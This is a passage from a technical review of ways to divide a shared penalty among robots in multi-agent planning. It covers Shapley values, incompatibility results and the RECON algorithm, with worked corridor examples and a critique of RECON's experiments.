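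Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, with $gb$ in place of $v$. They want the individual amounts to add up to the group's blame (*efficiency*) and to stay the same if the agents are renamed (*symmetry*). They also want an agent to get more blame in one scenario than in another if it contributes more to every group's blame there (*strong monotonicity*). H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. It gives each robot 0.44 when there are two robots and 0.26 when there are three. If detours cost nothing, these values become 1/2 and 1/3, which for a penalty of 12 give the familiar charges of 6 and 4.

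If the robots had no radio, two with big shelves would be as blameworthy as before, because either could clear the corridor without the other's help. Three would have to coordinate, and their blame would fall towards 0 as the cost of coordinating approached $W$. The other rules here don't distinguish between cases where one robot can clear the corridor alone and cases where robots must coordinate.

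The robot without a shelf has blame 0 only if it has no influence over the others. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a committee of seven that rejects a bill needing four votes. One member voted no. She believed that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, that social pressure would raise those chances at some cost, and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000. Her blame is 0.073, out of 0.390 for the whole group. If changing her vote would cost 500 instead, her blame is 0.120. A member with the same beliefs who voted *yes* still gets 0.022, because she could have joined in pressuring the others. Likewise, a robot without a shelf would get some blame if it could have signalled the others to wait.

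This rule is poorly suited to training warehouse robots. Each robot's model leaves out side effects, so it assigns the harm zero probability, which makes $\delta$ 0 and every robot blameless. Friedenberg and Halpern allow the judge to use the beliefs that the agent ought to have had instead, but then the judge must decide what a robot ought to have known, which is also difficult. The rule is better suited to judging afterwards whether the people who deployed the robots should have foreseen the blockage. It also covers only one action per agent, while a delivery takes many.

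Some philosophers reject the idea of dividing responsibility for a joint outcome. Friedenberg and Halpern cite D. E. Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and can't be separated into a contribution from each. The law doesn't always divide responsibility either. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full damages from any one of the liable parties, who must then try to recover some of the money from the others. The victim still receives the damages only once, whereas the difference reward would penalize each robot by 12.

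### Properties that cannot hold together

When agents act over many steps, the charge should give each agent a reason to choose a better policy. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study a team whose joint policy earns less than the best possible one. They call the shortfall the inefficiency, $\Delta$, and divide it among the agents. For any group $C$, they also calculate $\Delta_C$, the part of the shortfall that $C$ could recover by changing its own policies while the other agents kept theirs. Counting only the penalty, the blocked corridor has $\Delta = 12$. With two big shelves, either robot could recover all 12 alone. With three, one robot alone could recover nothing, but any two could recover all 12.

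They add a condition they call *performance monotonicity*. If one agent switches to a policy that is at least as good for the team while the other agents' policies stay fixed, its blame must not go up. They then prove that no rule can satisfy this condition along with efficiency, symmetry and *invariance*, which requires that an agent with no effect on what any group could recover receives no blame.

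A small example shows the conflict. Suppose robot 1 can carry two big shelves at once and robot 2 carries one. If robot 1 takes two shelves into the corridor, it blocks the way whatever robot 2 does. Adding robot 2 to any group makes no difference, so invariance gives it a blame of 0, and efficiency gives robot 1 the full penalty of 12. If robot 1 takes only one shelf, the penalty is still 12, but both robots now contribute to it equally, so symmetry gives each a blame of 6. Taking the second shelf therefore doubles robot 1's blame without changing the team's result, which violates performance monotonicity.

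Not everyone would want to forbid it. A robot that can block a corridor on its own seems more to blame than one that needs a partner, even if the people waiting can't tell the difference. But a designer who wants each charge to follow the team's result, given what the others are doing, must give up one of the other three conditions.

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare five rules. *Marginal contribution* charges an agent whatever it could have recovered alone, so it works like the difference reward, with the agent's best alternative in place of its absence. *Max-efficient rationality* hands out as much blame as it can without charging any group more than that group could have recovered. The *Banzhaf index* uses the same differences as the Shapley value but gives every group the weight $1/2^{k-1}$. They also propose a rule of their own, *average participation*:

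$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^k - 1} \sum_{C \subseteq \mathcal{A} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{c_i}{1 + \sum_{j \in C} c_j}\,\Delta_{C \cup \{i\}}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ makes a difference to at least one group and 0 otherwise. For each group an agent belongs to, the rule divides what that group could have recovered equally among the members that make a difference, and assigns the agent one share. It then averages these shares over all groups.

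On the corridor, the five rules give these charges:

| Rule | Two big shelves: each (total) | Three big shelves: each (total) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 12 (24) | 0 (0) |
| Max-efficient rationality | 6 (12), if it breaks ties evenly | 0 (0) |
| Shapley value | 6 (12) | 4 (12) |
| Banzhaf index | 6 (12) | 6 (18) |
| Average participation | 6 (12) | 2.29 (6.86) |

Average participation never assigns more total blame than the harm, and it satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity that applies only when the same agents make a difference in both cases. This weaker form doesn't apply to the example of the robot with two shelves, because robot 2 makes a difference in only one of the cases. However, the rule leaves a lot of harm unassigned. Oddly, adding a fourth robot that has no shelf and receives no blame also lowers the blame on each of the other three from 2.29 to 2.13,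 because there are more groups to average over.

Two simulations test these rules. In a grid world, agent 1 steers a character around dangerous cells, and agent 2 can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. Agent 2 plans its interventions using a model of agent 1, and the experimenters vary the model's accuracy. With an accurate model, agent 2 does the best it can for the team, so a rule that rewards good performance should assign it the least blame in that case. Marginal contribution, max-efficient rationality and average participation did so. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index assigned agent 2 less blame when its model was wrong than when it was accurate.

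The second simulation resembles the corridor with too many robots. Four agents move along a graph, and at each step the team receives a reward if enough of them pick the lower path and a penalty otherwise. All four always pick the upper path. When one agent switching would have been enough to earn the reward, marginal contribution assigned each of the four the whole shortfall. When two had to switch, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame, and the Banzhaf index assigned more in total than the team had lost. The Shapley value assigned the full shortfall in total at every setting. Average participation assigned less as the number of agents that had to switch increased. By its formula, the total falls from the whole shortfall when one agent is enough to a fifteenth of it when all four have to switch.

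Triantafyllou and colleagues also looked at what happens when the program dividing the blame has only an estimate of each agent's policy. A Shapley value calculated from the estimate typically assigned an agent too much blame, and more so as the estimate got worse. Assigning the lowest blame consistent with the uncertainty prevents this but leaves more of the shortfall unassigned. This problem matters less in a warehouse where one program has all the robots' plans than it would for agents from different companies. They conclude that no single rule is best. The corridor example supports this, since the rule with the cleanest incentive assigns no blame to any of the three robots blocking the corridor.

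### Dividing responsibility when chance plays a part

In the corridor example, the outcome depends only on the shelves. Mu and Najib study cases in which chance also affects the outcome. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6.

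Their rule is again a Shapley value. For each group of agents, $v$ is the probability of the crash if the group does what it did and everyone outside it does their best to avoid the crash. With both cars refusing to brake, the probability is 1. If only car 1 refuses, it is 0.6, the chance that car 2 slides. If only car 2 refuses, it is 0.2, and if both brake, it is 0.12. The responsibilities are

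$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 - 0.12) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.2) = 0.64 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 - 0.12) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.6) = 0.24$$

for car 1 and car 2. Both drove the same way, but car 1 bears more of the responsibility because its brakes would probably have worked. The two numbers add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 belongs to the snow, since that much risk was there whatever the cars did. Subtracting one car at a time, as the difference reward does, would give 0.8 and 0.4, a total of 1.2.

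For the corridor, this rule gives each of two robots a responsibility of 1/2 and each of three robots 1/3, the usual Shapley shares. It adds a way to exclude harm that nobody could have prevented. RECON also ties blame to how much an agent could have reduced the penalty. Under such a rule, a car with better brakes receives more blame for the same conduct, which might encourage companies to choose cheaper brakes.

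Mu and Najib also consider agents that choose a strategy by weighing their reward against the responsibility they would bear. They show how to compute a Nash equilibrium for these agents, which is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. For goals such as reaching a place or staying out of danger, the memory this takes provably grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, but the computing time could still be very long. They don't claim to have formalised moral responsibility, on which they see no consensus.

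### Is the Shapley value too expensive?

Rustagi and Saisubramanian rate seven ways of dividing a joint penalty, including their own. Each method compares the real situation with alternative ones, called counterfactuals, and counts as scalable if it can generate them for a few hundred agents with little computation. They also rate whether each agent can plan by itself once the penalty is divided, whether the method works for agents of different kinds, and whether its counterfactuals change only the features relevant to the side effect.

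| Method | Scalable | Separate planning | Mixed agents | Side-effect-specific counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Difference reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | After modification |
| Action Not Taken | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| D++ | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wonderful Life Utility | No | Yes | No | No |
| Value decomposition | No | No | Yes | No |
| RECON | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

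Action Not Taken is another counterfactual rule. Value decomposition learns a separate value for each agent and combines them to estimate the team's expected total reward. A comparison table in which only the proposed method meets every criterion deserves some checking. Among the alternatives, the Shapley value has the strongest theoretical basis.

Computing the formula directly is impractical for large teams because it runs over every group of robots, and 100 robots form about $10^{30}$ groups. In *Blame Attribution for Multi-Agent Path Finding Execution Failures*, Natan, Stern and Kalech (2023) found it slow even with far smaller numbers. They simulated up to 12 agents following planned routes across a 12-by-12 grid, where some agents sped up or fell behind and got in one another's way. They divided the resulting delay among the individual faults, so that a warehouse's planners would know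 which ones mattered. With 13 faults, computing the exact Shapley values took 36 seconds on average.

Their faster method first looks for *useful repairs*, sets of faults whose removal would have shortened the delay. It calculates Shapley values within each useful repair of up to a chosen size, adds up each fault's values and rescales the totals to sum to 1. With repairs of up to four faults, the calculation for 13 faults took 1.6 seconds, about 22 times faster than the exact calculation. An older method, which samples sets of faults at random, took 3.5 seconds. Average errors were similar, at 0.146 for useful repairs and 0.156 for sampling.

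The error of 0.146 is the straight-line distance between the approximate list of shares and the exact one. That is sizeable, because if 13 faults shared the blame equally, the exact list would be only 0.28 away from a list of zeros. The approximation can also break the properties that make the Shapley value attractive. In an example from Natan and colleagues, the exact shares of four faults are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, but the approximation gives 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0.2, so a fault that contributed nothing gets a fifth of the blame. They tested at most 13 faults, so their results don't show that the method would work for hundreds of robots.

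Random sampling is more promising at that size. A program can draw random orders of arrival and average what each robot adds to the penalty. A hard case is 100 robots with big shelves and the threshold penalty of 12, because a robot adds 12 in one order out of a hundred and nothing in the others. Each robot's true share is 0.12, and about 9,900 random orders reduce the typical error to a tenth of that. This takes about a million very simple calculations, which a computer can do quickly, but a program that has to divide the penalty in thousands of different joint states must repeat the work for each one.

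For the penalty that Rustagi and Saisubramanian use in their experiments, none of this is necessary. That penalty depends only on how many robots share each relevant feature value, such as a big shelf, and it adds up over the values. Robots with the same value are interchangeable, so by symmetry they split that part of the penalty equally, and robots without it pay none of it. The exact Shapley value is

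$$\phi_i = \sum_{q} \frac{\beta_q \log(\alpha_q N_q + 1)}{N_q}$$

where $q$ runs over the feature values that robot $i$ has, and $N_q$ is the number of robots that share each one. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 throughout, three robots carry big shelves with $\beta = 10$, and two carry small ones with $\beta = 2$. Each big shelf costs its robot 4.62 and each small one 1.10. The calculation takes one count and one division per feature value, for five robots or for five hundred.

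Rustagi and Saisubramanian's claim that the Shapley value doesn't scale therefore holds for an exact calculation with an arbitrary penalty, but not for the penalty used in their experiments. They didn't test the Shapley value, so it is unknown whether it would have done as well as RECON.

The Shapley value's entry in the last column also seems harsh. Rustagi and Saisubramanian object that existing methods vary every feature of the state, including where a robot is standing, when only the shelves matter. But the Shapley formula doesn't prescribe what it means to leave a robot out of a group. A designer can define $v(C)$ by removing the big shelves of the robots outside $C$ and changing nothing else. Rustagi and Saisubramanian adjust the difference reward in the same way, and the table lists it as "after modification". The Shapley value could have the same entry.

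## How does blame assignment change what the agents do?

Dividing a penalty affects a robot's route only once the robot plans with its share. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's algorithm, RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors), turns one joint penalty into a separate penalty function for each robot. Each robot then replans with its own function, and no planner has to search the whole team's joint plans.

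### From a joint penalty to new plans

In RECON, each robot first computes its naive policy, the one that is best for its own delivery. A central program, the *metareasoner*, collects these policies, and its monitor estimates the penalty they would incur together. If that penalty exceeds a tolerance chosen by the designer, the metareasoner's *blame resolver* divides it among the robots and compiles a local penalty function for each. The robots then replan. Rustagi and Saisubramanian set the tolerance to zero in their experiments, so any joint penalty triggers the division.

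All this happens before the robots set out again, and they don't need to communicate on the way. Rustagi and Saisubramanian write on a conference poster that they chose this design because central planning doesn't scale to many robots and communication isn't feasible in every setting.

However, the metareasoner needs the penalty function and the policies of all the robots. To calculate blame, it also needs a list of the features of the environment each robot can change, the joint states the robots could reach, and the largest possible joint penalty. A company that runs its own warehouse could supply all of this, but competing companies whose robots share a pavement probably wouldn't disclose their policies.

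RECON replans with lexicographic value iteration, an algorithm by Wray and colleagues. Ordinary value iteration starts every state at a value of zero, then repeatedly recalculates each value from the values of the states that can follow. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor, so with $\gamma = 0.95$ the error halves within 14 passes. The lexicographic version does this first for the delivery. It then removes the actions outside the allowed margin and runs value iteration on the local penalties with the remaining actions.

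The penalties only rank the remaining actions, so doubling all of one robot's penalties wouldn't change its plan. A robot's plan depends on how its own penalties compare across states, so whether robot B gets more or less blame doesn't affect robot A's plan. Comparing blame between robots matters only if the designer uses it to decide which of them should replan.

Wray and colleagues also allow the order of the objectives to vary from state to state. In their example, a tired driver of a semi-autonomous car prioritizes roads where the car can drive itself, while an alert driver prioritizes travel time. A warehouse could prioritize avoiding side effects in a corridor that leads to a fire exit. RECON instead puts deliveries first everywhere.

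### Counterfactual neighbours

The blame resolver measures a robot's contribution by comparing the actual joint state with others that didn't occur. A *counterfactual neighbour* of a joint state differs from it only in dynamic global features, the parts of the shared environment that robots can change. An *agent-specific* counterfactual neighbour differs only in the features that one robot controls. For a robot in the corridor with a big shelf, the agent-specific neighbours are the states in which it stands in the same place with a small shelf or none, and the other robots and their shelves are unchanged.

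A neighbour is *valid* if the robots could reach it from their starting state. For example, a robot whose only job is to fetch a big shelf could be in the corridor with no shelf, but never with a small one.

RECON varies only these features because the penalty depends on nothing else. This also saves a lot of computing. On a 15 by 15 grid, a robot has 675 combinations of position and shelf size, so there are 674 alternatives to the actual one. If only the shelf size can vary, there are two alternatives, so a hundred robots need at most 200 comparisons per joint state.

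However, blame depends on what would happen if the robot carried a smaller shelf, a change it may be unable to make. Each robot in the warehouse has particular shelves to fetch, so it responds to a penalty by taking another route. The counterfactuals leave out changes of route, so a robot whose only way to the counter leads through the corridor gets as much blame there as a robot with a free aisle beside it.

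Write $d_i(s)$ for the reducible amount, meaning how far robot $i$ could have lowered the joint penalty by changing its own features:

$$d_i(s) = R_N(s) - \min_{s' \in s_c^{i,v}} R_N(s')$$

Here $s_c^{i,v}$ is the set of valid counterfactual neighbours specific to robot $i$. RECON's blame formulas are then

$$b_i(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_N^* + \epsilon + d_i(s)\big), \qquad B_i(s) = \frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_{j} b_j(s)}\, R_N(s)$$

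where $R_N^*$ is the largest joint penalty possible in any state, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number, 0.0001 in the experiments, that prevents division by zero.

The reducible amount can be negative if every alternative is worse than what happened, for example, when a robot isn't carrying a shelf and its only alternative is to carry one. Adding $R_N^*$ and then halving puts the amount in the range from 0 to $R_N^*$. The second formula scales these numbers so that they add up to the joint penalty.

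The result becomes the robot's local penalty:

$$R_N^i(s_i) = B_i(s)$$

where $s_i$ is robot $i$'s own part of the joint state $s$.

### A worked example

In its full form, the logarithmic penalty from the experiments adds up every value of every shared feature that contributes to the harm:

$$R_N(s) = \sum_{d} \sum_{q \in d} \beta_q \log(\alpha_d N_q + 1)$$

Here $d$ is a feature, such as shelf size, $q$ is one of its values, such as "big", and $N_q$ is the number of robots with that value. Rustagi and Saisubramanian say RECON works with any other penalty function.

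The following example applies their formulas to invented numbers and isn't taken from their experiments. Robots A and B carry big shelves through a corridor and robot C carries a small one. With $\beta = 10$ for big shelves, $\beta = 2$ for small ones and $\alpha = 1$, the joint penalty is

$$10\ln(1+2) + 2\ln(1+1) = 12.37$$

The actual penalty for the three robots is about 12.4, and the largest possible is $10 \ln 4 = 13.86$, when all of them carry big shelves. If A had carried nothing, the penalty would have been 8.32, so A's reducible amount is 4.05, and so is B's. If C had carried nothing, it would have been 10.99, so C's reducible amount is 1.39.

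For A and B, $b_i$ is half of 13.86 + 4.05, or 8.96 each. For C, it is half of 13.86 + 1.39, or 7.62. The three values add up to 25.54. A's blame is therefore 4.34, which is 8.96/25.54 of the joint penalty, and C's is 3.69.

| Robot | Shelf | Reducible amount | RECON's blame | Blame in proportion to the reducible amount | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Big | 4.05 | 4.34 | 5.28 | 5.49 |
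| B | Big | 4.05 | 4.34 | 5.28 | 5.49 |
| C | Small | 1.39 | 3.69 | 1.81 | 1.39 |

A could have lowered the penalty almost three times as much as C, yet it gets only about 17% more blame. This is because RECON adds the constant $R_N^*$, which is 13.86 here, to every robot's reducible amount before comparing them, so the difference of 2.67 between A and C becomes relatively small. C ends up with more than twice the blame it would get if the shares were proportional to the reducible amounts.

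A bigger fleet makes the shares even more equal, because $R_N^*$ is the largest possible penalty for the whole fleet. With 25 robots, the same formula gives $R_N^*$ = 34.13. If A, B and C meet in the corridor as before, A gets only 7.5% more blame than C.

As long as no reducible amount is negative, the worst offender never gets more than twice the blame of a robot that had nothing to do with the harm, because $R_N^* + d_i$ lies between $R_N^*$ and twice $R_N^*$.

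### The bystander

The constant is more useful when no robot can reduce the harm alone. Suppose three robots carry big shelves through the corridor and a fourth passes through without a shelf. The threshold penalty is 12 whenever at least two big shelves are in the corridor. The reducible amount is zero for every robot, because removing one big shelf would still leave two. All four robots therefore have the same $b_i$, and each gets a blame of 3.

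| | Difference reward | Shapley value | RECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two big shelves: each carrier | 12 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Two big shelves: the bystander | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Three big shelves: each carrier | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Three big shelves: the bystander | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Unlike the difference reward, RECON gives the three carriers a reason to leave the corridor, which now has a penalty of 3 for each of them. The aisle still has a penalty of 0, because RECON starts every local penalty at zero and no robot went that way. The carriers will take the detour if the margin allows it.

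The bystander has the same incentive, because it gets a penalty of 3 for wherever it happened to be at the time. It may take a longer route that helps nobody. Rustagi and Saisubramanian say their formula penalises agents less if they are already making their best efforts. It does so for the bystander when there are two big shelves, but when there are three, the bystander gets as much blame as the robots blocking the way.

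In a large fleet, robots that did no harm can get most of the blame. Suppose two of 25 robots block the corridor with big shelves and the other 23 contribute nothing. Each of the two gets a blame of 0.89 and each of the others gets 0.44, so the 23 receive 85% of the penalty.

A much smaller constant would work just as well for the three carriers. A designer could set negative reducible amounts to zero, add only $\epsilon$ to each amount, and divide the penalty in proportion. With three big shelves, each of the four robots would still get 3. With two, the carriers would get 6 each and the bystander almost nothing, and the 23 robots in the large fleet would also get almost no blame. Rustagi and Saisubramanian add $R_N^*$ to avoid blame that is negative or exceeds the joint penalty, but the simpler rule also avoids both. The Shapley value protects the bystander even with three big shelves.

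### When the other robots have moved

Blame is defined for a joint state, but each robot plans with its local state, which doesn't include the other robots. With three robots on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, each position of robot A occurs in 160,000 joint states. The local penalty formula gives A a value for each of these joint states but doesn't specify which one A should keep. Taken literally, the algorithm overwrites A's value each time it reaches another joint state with A in the same position.

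Suppose only A and B are working, both with big shelves, and the threshold penalty applies. A's blame for being in the corridor is 6 if B is also there and 0 otherwise. If A keeps the 6 and B changes its route, A will avoid the corridor even when B is no longer there. If A keeps the 0, it has no reason to avoid the corridor when B is there. An average weighted by how often B is present would be more sensible than either value, but it also goes out of date once B changes its route.

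The demonstration with real robots avoids this difficulty. According to Rustagi and Saisubramanian's project page, the penalty applies when either or both of the two robots carry a box over a marked spot. Even one robot does harm there, so it is right to attach the penalty to the spot. A harder test would use spots that are harmless for one robot to cross alone but not for both to cross together.

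RECON can also miss a penalty it should include. It calculates blame for the joint policy the robots started with, so it doesn't cover places they would visit only under a different one. If the warehouse has a second corridor that no robot used at first, the local penalty there is still zero, and A and B may both reroute through that corridor and block it instead.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian predict the penalty in unseen situations with supervised learning, which fits a model to known examples, in this case the local penalties from the initial joint policy. In the warehouse, the model predicts a penalty from the shelf's size, its processing stage, and whether the robot is in a narrow corridor. It doesn't use the robot's position, so what it learns about one corridor applies to all of them. Shelf size and processing stage each have three possible values and the corridor feature has two, so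 there are at most 18 combinations.

A second version adds the counterfactual neighbours to the examples. If the robots always carried big shelves through the corridor, the original examples include no robot in the corridor without a big shelf. The counterfactuals add that case, so the model can learn that the shelf makes a difference. Rustagi and Saisubramanian report in an earlier version of the paper that this helped in some settings.

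Generalising prevents the robots from moving the blockage to the second corridor, but it also makes them more cautious when they are alone. The warehouse features don't include the number of other robots nearby, so the model can learn that a big shelf in a corridor tends to go with a penalty, but not that one big shelf is harmless and two are not. A robot that follows the model's predictions will therefore avoid an empty corridor as readily as a full one.

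Blaming bystanders can also distort the predictions. Suppose the model for the fleet of 25 predicts a penalty of 0.89 for each step with a big shelf in the corridor and 0.44 for each step elsewhere. Without discounting, the total penalty is 8.9 for ten steps through the corridor and 6.2 for the fourteen-step aisle, so the robot still chooses the aisle. If the aisle took 21 steps, the total there would be 9.3, and the robot would go through the corridor to keep its own penalty down.

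### When every robot takes the detour

With two big shelves in the corridor and no bystander, A and B each get a blame of 6. Only one of them has to leave, but they have the same blame and the same options, and each plans without accounting for the other's new route. If the margin allows them to take the aisle, both do. Their deliveries then lose 4.44 in total, although it would have been enough for one agent to leave and lose 2.22. With three big shelves, all three agents leave and lose 6.66 in total, although it would have been enough for two to leave.

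This waste depends on how much longer the detour is. Rustagi and Saisubramanian write that robots in their simulated warehouse can do their jobs with or without going through a corridor. If the other route is equally short, all the robots can take it without harm, unless having so many there creates a new problem.

This difficulty is familiar in multi-agent learning. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Pareto-selection problem. It arises when a team has several equally good joint plans and agents that choose separately may follow different ones. In the corridor, the two good plans are for A to leave and for B to leave. If A follows the first and B the second, both leave.

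Bhustali and colleagues measured how much such problems reduce performance in a system of four deteriorating components, with one agent responsible for inspecting and repairing each. The system was small enough that they could compute a near-optimal central plan for comparison. When the system needed all four components, agents that acted separately did only 0.3% worse than the central plan on average. When any one working component was enough, they did 10.3% worse, and even the best learning method did 6.3% worse. The second case resembles the corridor, where only one of the two robots needs to act.

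They also analysed a simplified one-step version of the problem and found that methods which build the team's value from separate values for each agent can go wrong when there is this kind of redundancy. RECON's local penalties are also separate for each agent, so they can't represent that exactly one of A and B should leave. The 10.3% figure doesn't apply to RECON, because the agents in that study learned by trial and error and couldn't fully observe their components.

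Rustagi and Saisubramanian's partial remedy is to update only some of the robots. They rank the robots by blame, let those at the top replan and leave the rest on their naive policies. In most of their experiments they updated the top half, because in an earlier test updating more robots had reduced the penalty little further. With two robots in the corridor, updating one gives the ideal result, but A and B have equal blame, so something else has to determine which one replans.

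The right fraction of agents to update depends on the harm. If ten robots with big shelves share a corridor where only one may stay, nine have to leave, so updating half leaves the corridor blocked. The constant in the blame formula also makes the ranking less accurate. With three robots carrying big shelves and one bystander, all four have a blame of 3. If two are picked at random to replan, the bystander is picked half the time, and then the corridor stays blocked. The Shapley value would rank the bystander last.

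Another option is to run RECON again on the new joint policy. Rustagi and Saisubramanian reject this because it takes too much computation, and in the earlier version of their paper they add that it doesn't guarantee an improvement in every round. In the corridor, for example, the robots would alternate between two routes. In the first round, A and B both move to the aisle. In the second, the monitor finds no harm, and since the algorithm starts by resetting all local penalties to zero, the robots return to their naive policies and block the corridor again. The third round sends them back to the aisle. A designer could stop this by keeping the old penalties, but then both robots would take the detour permanently.

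A similar cycle can occur while agents are moving. *Thinking Beyond Visibility* (2025) describes "Penalty Jittering", in which an agent moves away from another to avoid a penalty, loses sight of it and plans as if it weren't there. It then moves back, sees the other agent again and leaves once more. The proposed remedy is to give the agents a simple memory.

Agents can also make the team worse off when each makes a change that would have helped by itself. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents each choose a number and the team's reward is the product. At first, the first agent's choices average −0.25 and the second's average 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.06. A limit on update size lets each agent move its average by up to 1. The first agent does better by raising its average to 0.75,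 as long as the second's stays positive, and the second does better by lowering its average to −0.75, as long as the first's stays negative. Either change alone would raise the expected reward to 0.19, but together they lower it to −0.56.

If the second agent waits for the first to move, it sees 0.75 and goes up to 1.25 instead, and the reward rises to 0.94. Kuba and colleagues prove that updating agents one at a time, in any order, never lowers the team's expected reward, provided each agent accounts for the changes made before its own. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) uses a sequential scheme with the same guarantee. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar result, under idealised conditions, for updating one agent while the others stay fixed.

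Taking turns doesn't help if the agents work from old information. *Order Matters* (2023) proves that the guarantee fails when agents update in sequence but all reuse the same samples of the team's earlier behaviour. The blame RECON calculated for the initial joint policy is also old information, so letting A replan before B would change nothing if B kept its original penalty of 6.

Suppose instead that RECON recalculated blame after each robot replanned. With two big shelves, A moves to the aisle, the joint penalty falls to zero, and B stays. With three, each robot starts with a blame of 4. A leaves, but this alone doesn't open the corridor. B and C now have a blame of 4.8 each. B then leaves, which opens the corridor. C stays, so the team makes only the two detours it needs.

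Robots that took turns but considered only the joint penalty would not achieve this. With three big shelves, A can't lower the penalty by leaving, so it stays, and so do B and C. Kuba and colleagues' guarantee holds because nothing has got worse, but people still can't get through. The constant in RECON's formula makes the first robot move. But the guarantee doesn't extend to RECON, because each robot minimises its own share of the penalty rather than the team's total. Recalculating blame one robot at a time would also take 25 rounds for a fleet of 25, whereas RECON now takes one.

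## How well has blame assignment worked in experiments?

In a paper published at the robotics conference ICRA in May 2025, Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings with up to 100 robots, and with two robots on a real floor. In every setting, RECON left less harm than the methods they compared it with. The size of its advantage is harder to interpret, because they don't report how much the robots sacrificed on their own tasks, and the comparison methods may have been weaker than they needed to be.

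### Three simulated settings

In the first setting, underwater robots modelled on salps (small, jelly-like sea animals) collect two types of chemical samples from the seabed. Chemical residue may float around a robot carrying a sample, and several such robots near coral can damage it. The robots move on grids of 20 by 20 cells.

The second setting is a kitchen on 15-by-15 grids, named after the video game Overcooked. A fifth of the robots clean, and the others cook a fixed number of tomato and onion soups. The rubbish bins smell and attract flies, so the robots should keep soup ingredients away from them or dump the waste in a bin farther off. In the third setting, the warehouse, the harm comes from several robots carrying big shelves through the same narrow corridor at once.

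Each setting has five test maps, which differ in the positions of the coral, the bins or the corridors. The results are averages over these maps, so they show how RECON performs on new layouts of a familiar problem, but give less evidence of how it would perform on a new kind of problem.

The kitchen is an odd test of joint harm because one robot carrying an onion past a bin seems to do the same kind of damage as ten robots, only less of it. The coral and corridor cases fit the definition better, although the logarithmic penalty in the experiments can apply to a lone robot there too.

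RECON's assumption that robots never get in each other's way is also less realistic for the largest fleets. If the runs with 100 robots used the same kitchen grids, there was one robot for every two or three of the 225 cells, and robots that crowded would block each other almost constantly.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian compared three versions of RECON with the naive policies, the difference reward, and the *considerate reward*, in which a robot also gives weight to how others fare. The three versions were plain RECON and two generalised ones, which predict penalties in situations the robots haven't met. Half of the robots replanned under each method. All three versions of RECON did better than the alternatives in all three settings and across the range of fleet sizes. The paper shows the results in charts, and its text gives no percentage for the improvement.

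### How many robots have to replan?

In a separate test with 25 robots, Rustagi and Saisubramanian varied the share that replanned from 10% to 100%, starting with the robots that had the most blame. In two of the three settings, the penalty levelled off once about half had replanned.

Because the penalty is logarithmic, it should fall faster as more robots leave. With the values used in the earlier examples, 25 robots carrying big shelves in one corridor incur a penalty of 32.6. Sending 12 of them elsewhere lowers it by only 19%, to 26.4, and sending the last 13 away removes the other 81%. If the penalty levels off instead, the robots lower in the ranking probably either contributed little, which would mean RECON's ranking had picked out the right robots, or had no other way to do their jobs.

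In some cases, harm remained even when every robot replanned. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute this to the problem itself, not to a fault in RECON, because the task comes first and a robot may be unable to do it optimally without causing harm.

In the first version of their paper, they also wrote that updating every robot cut penalties by over 60% more. If they were comparing this with updating half the robots, the figure is hard to reconcile with a plateau unless most of the extra gain came from the third setting. In the latest version, they say only that updating every robot reduced the penalty but is infeasible for large systems.

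It isn't obvious why updating every robot would be infeasible. Each robot replans by itself, so replanning for the second half should take about as long as for the first. If the published run times are for updating half the robots, updating all of them would at most double those times, to less than 25 minutes for 100 robots in the warehouse. There may be practical reasons not to update some robots, such as to avoid interrupting their work, but the experiments don't measure those.

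### Run times

The table gives the average time each method took to solve a problem with 100 robots, in minutes.

| Method | Underwater robots | Kitchen | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate reward | 1.1 | 121.3 | 9.1 |
| Difference reward | 2.9 | 174.4 | 10.0 |
| RECON | 4.0 | 205.1 | 12.4 |
| Generalised RECON, without counterfactual data | 5.5 | 254.4 | 16.1 |
| Generalised RECON, with counterfactual data | 5.7 | 288 | 19.0 |

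RECON takes between 18% and 38% longer than the difference reward. Generalisation and counterfactual data add another 40% to 53%. The kitchen is by far the slowest setting for every method, so RECON's way of dividing blame can't be the main reason it takes so long there. Nearly five hours would be fine for a plan computed overnight, but far too slow for a kitchen where the orders change every few minutes.

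Rustagi and Saisubramanian say that run time grows roughly in proportion to the number of robots. The table covers only one fleet size, so it can't confirm this. As written, RECON computes blame for every joint state, but 100 robots on a 20 by 20 grid have about $10^{260}$ combinations of positions. A program that finishes in four minutes must be computing blame for only a tiny fraction of these, presumably the ones that the robots pass through on their original routes.

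RECON produces plans for 100 robots in minutes in two of the three settings, which is good evidence that it is practical for fleets of this size. Planning for the whole team at once would be infeasible with that many robots.

### Two robots on a real floor

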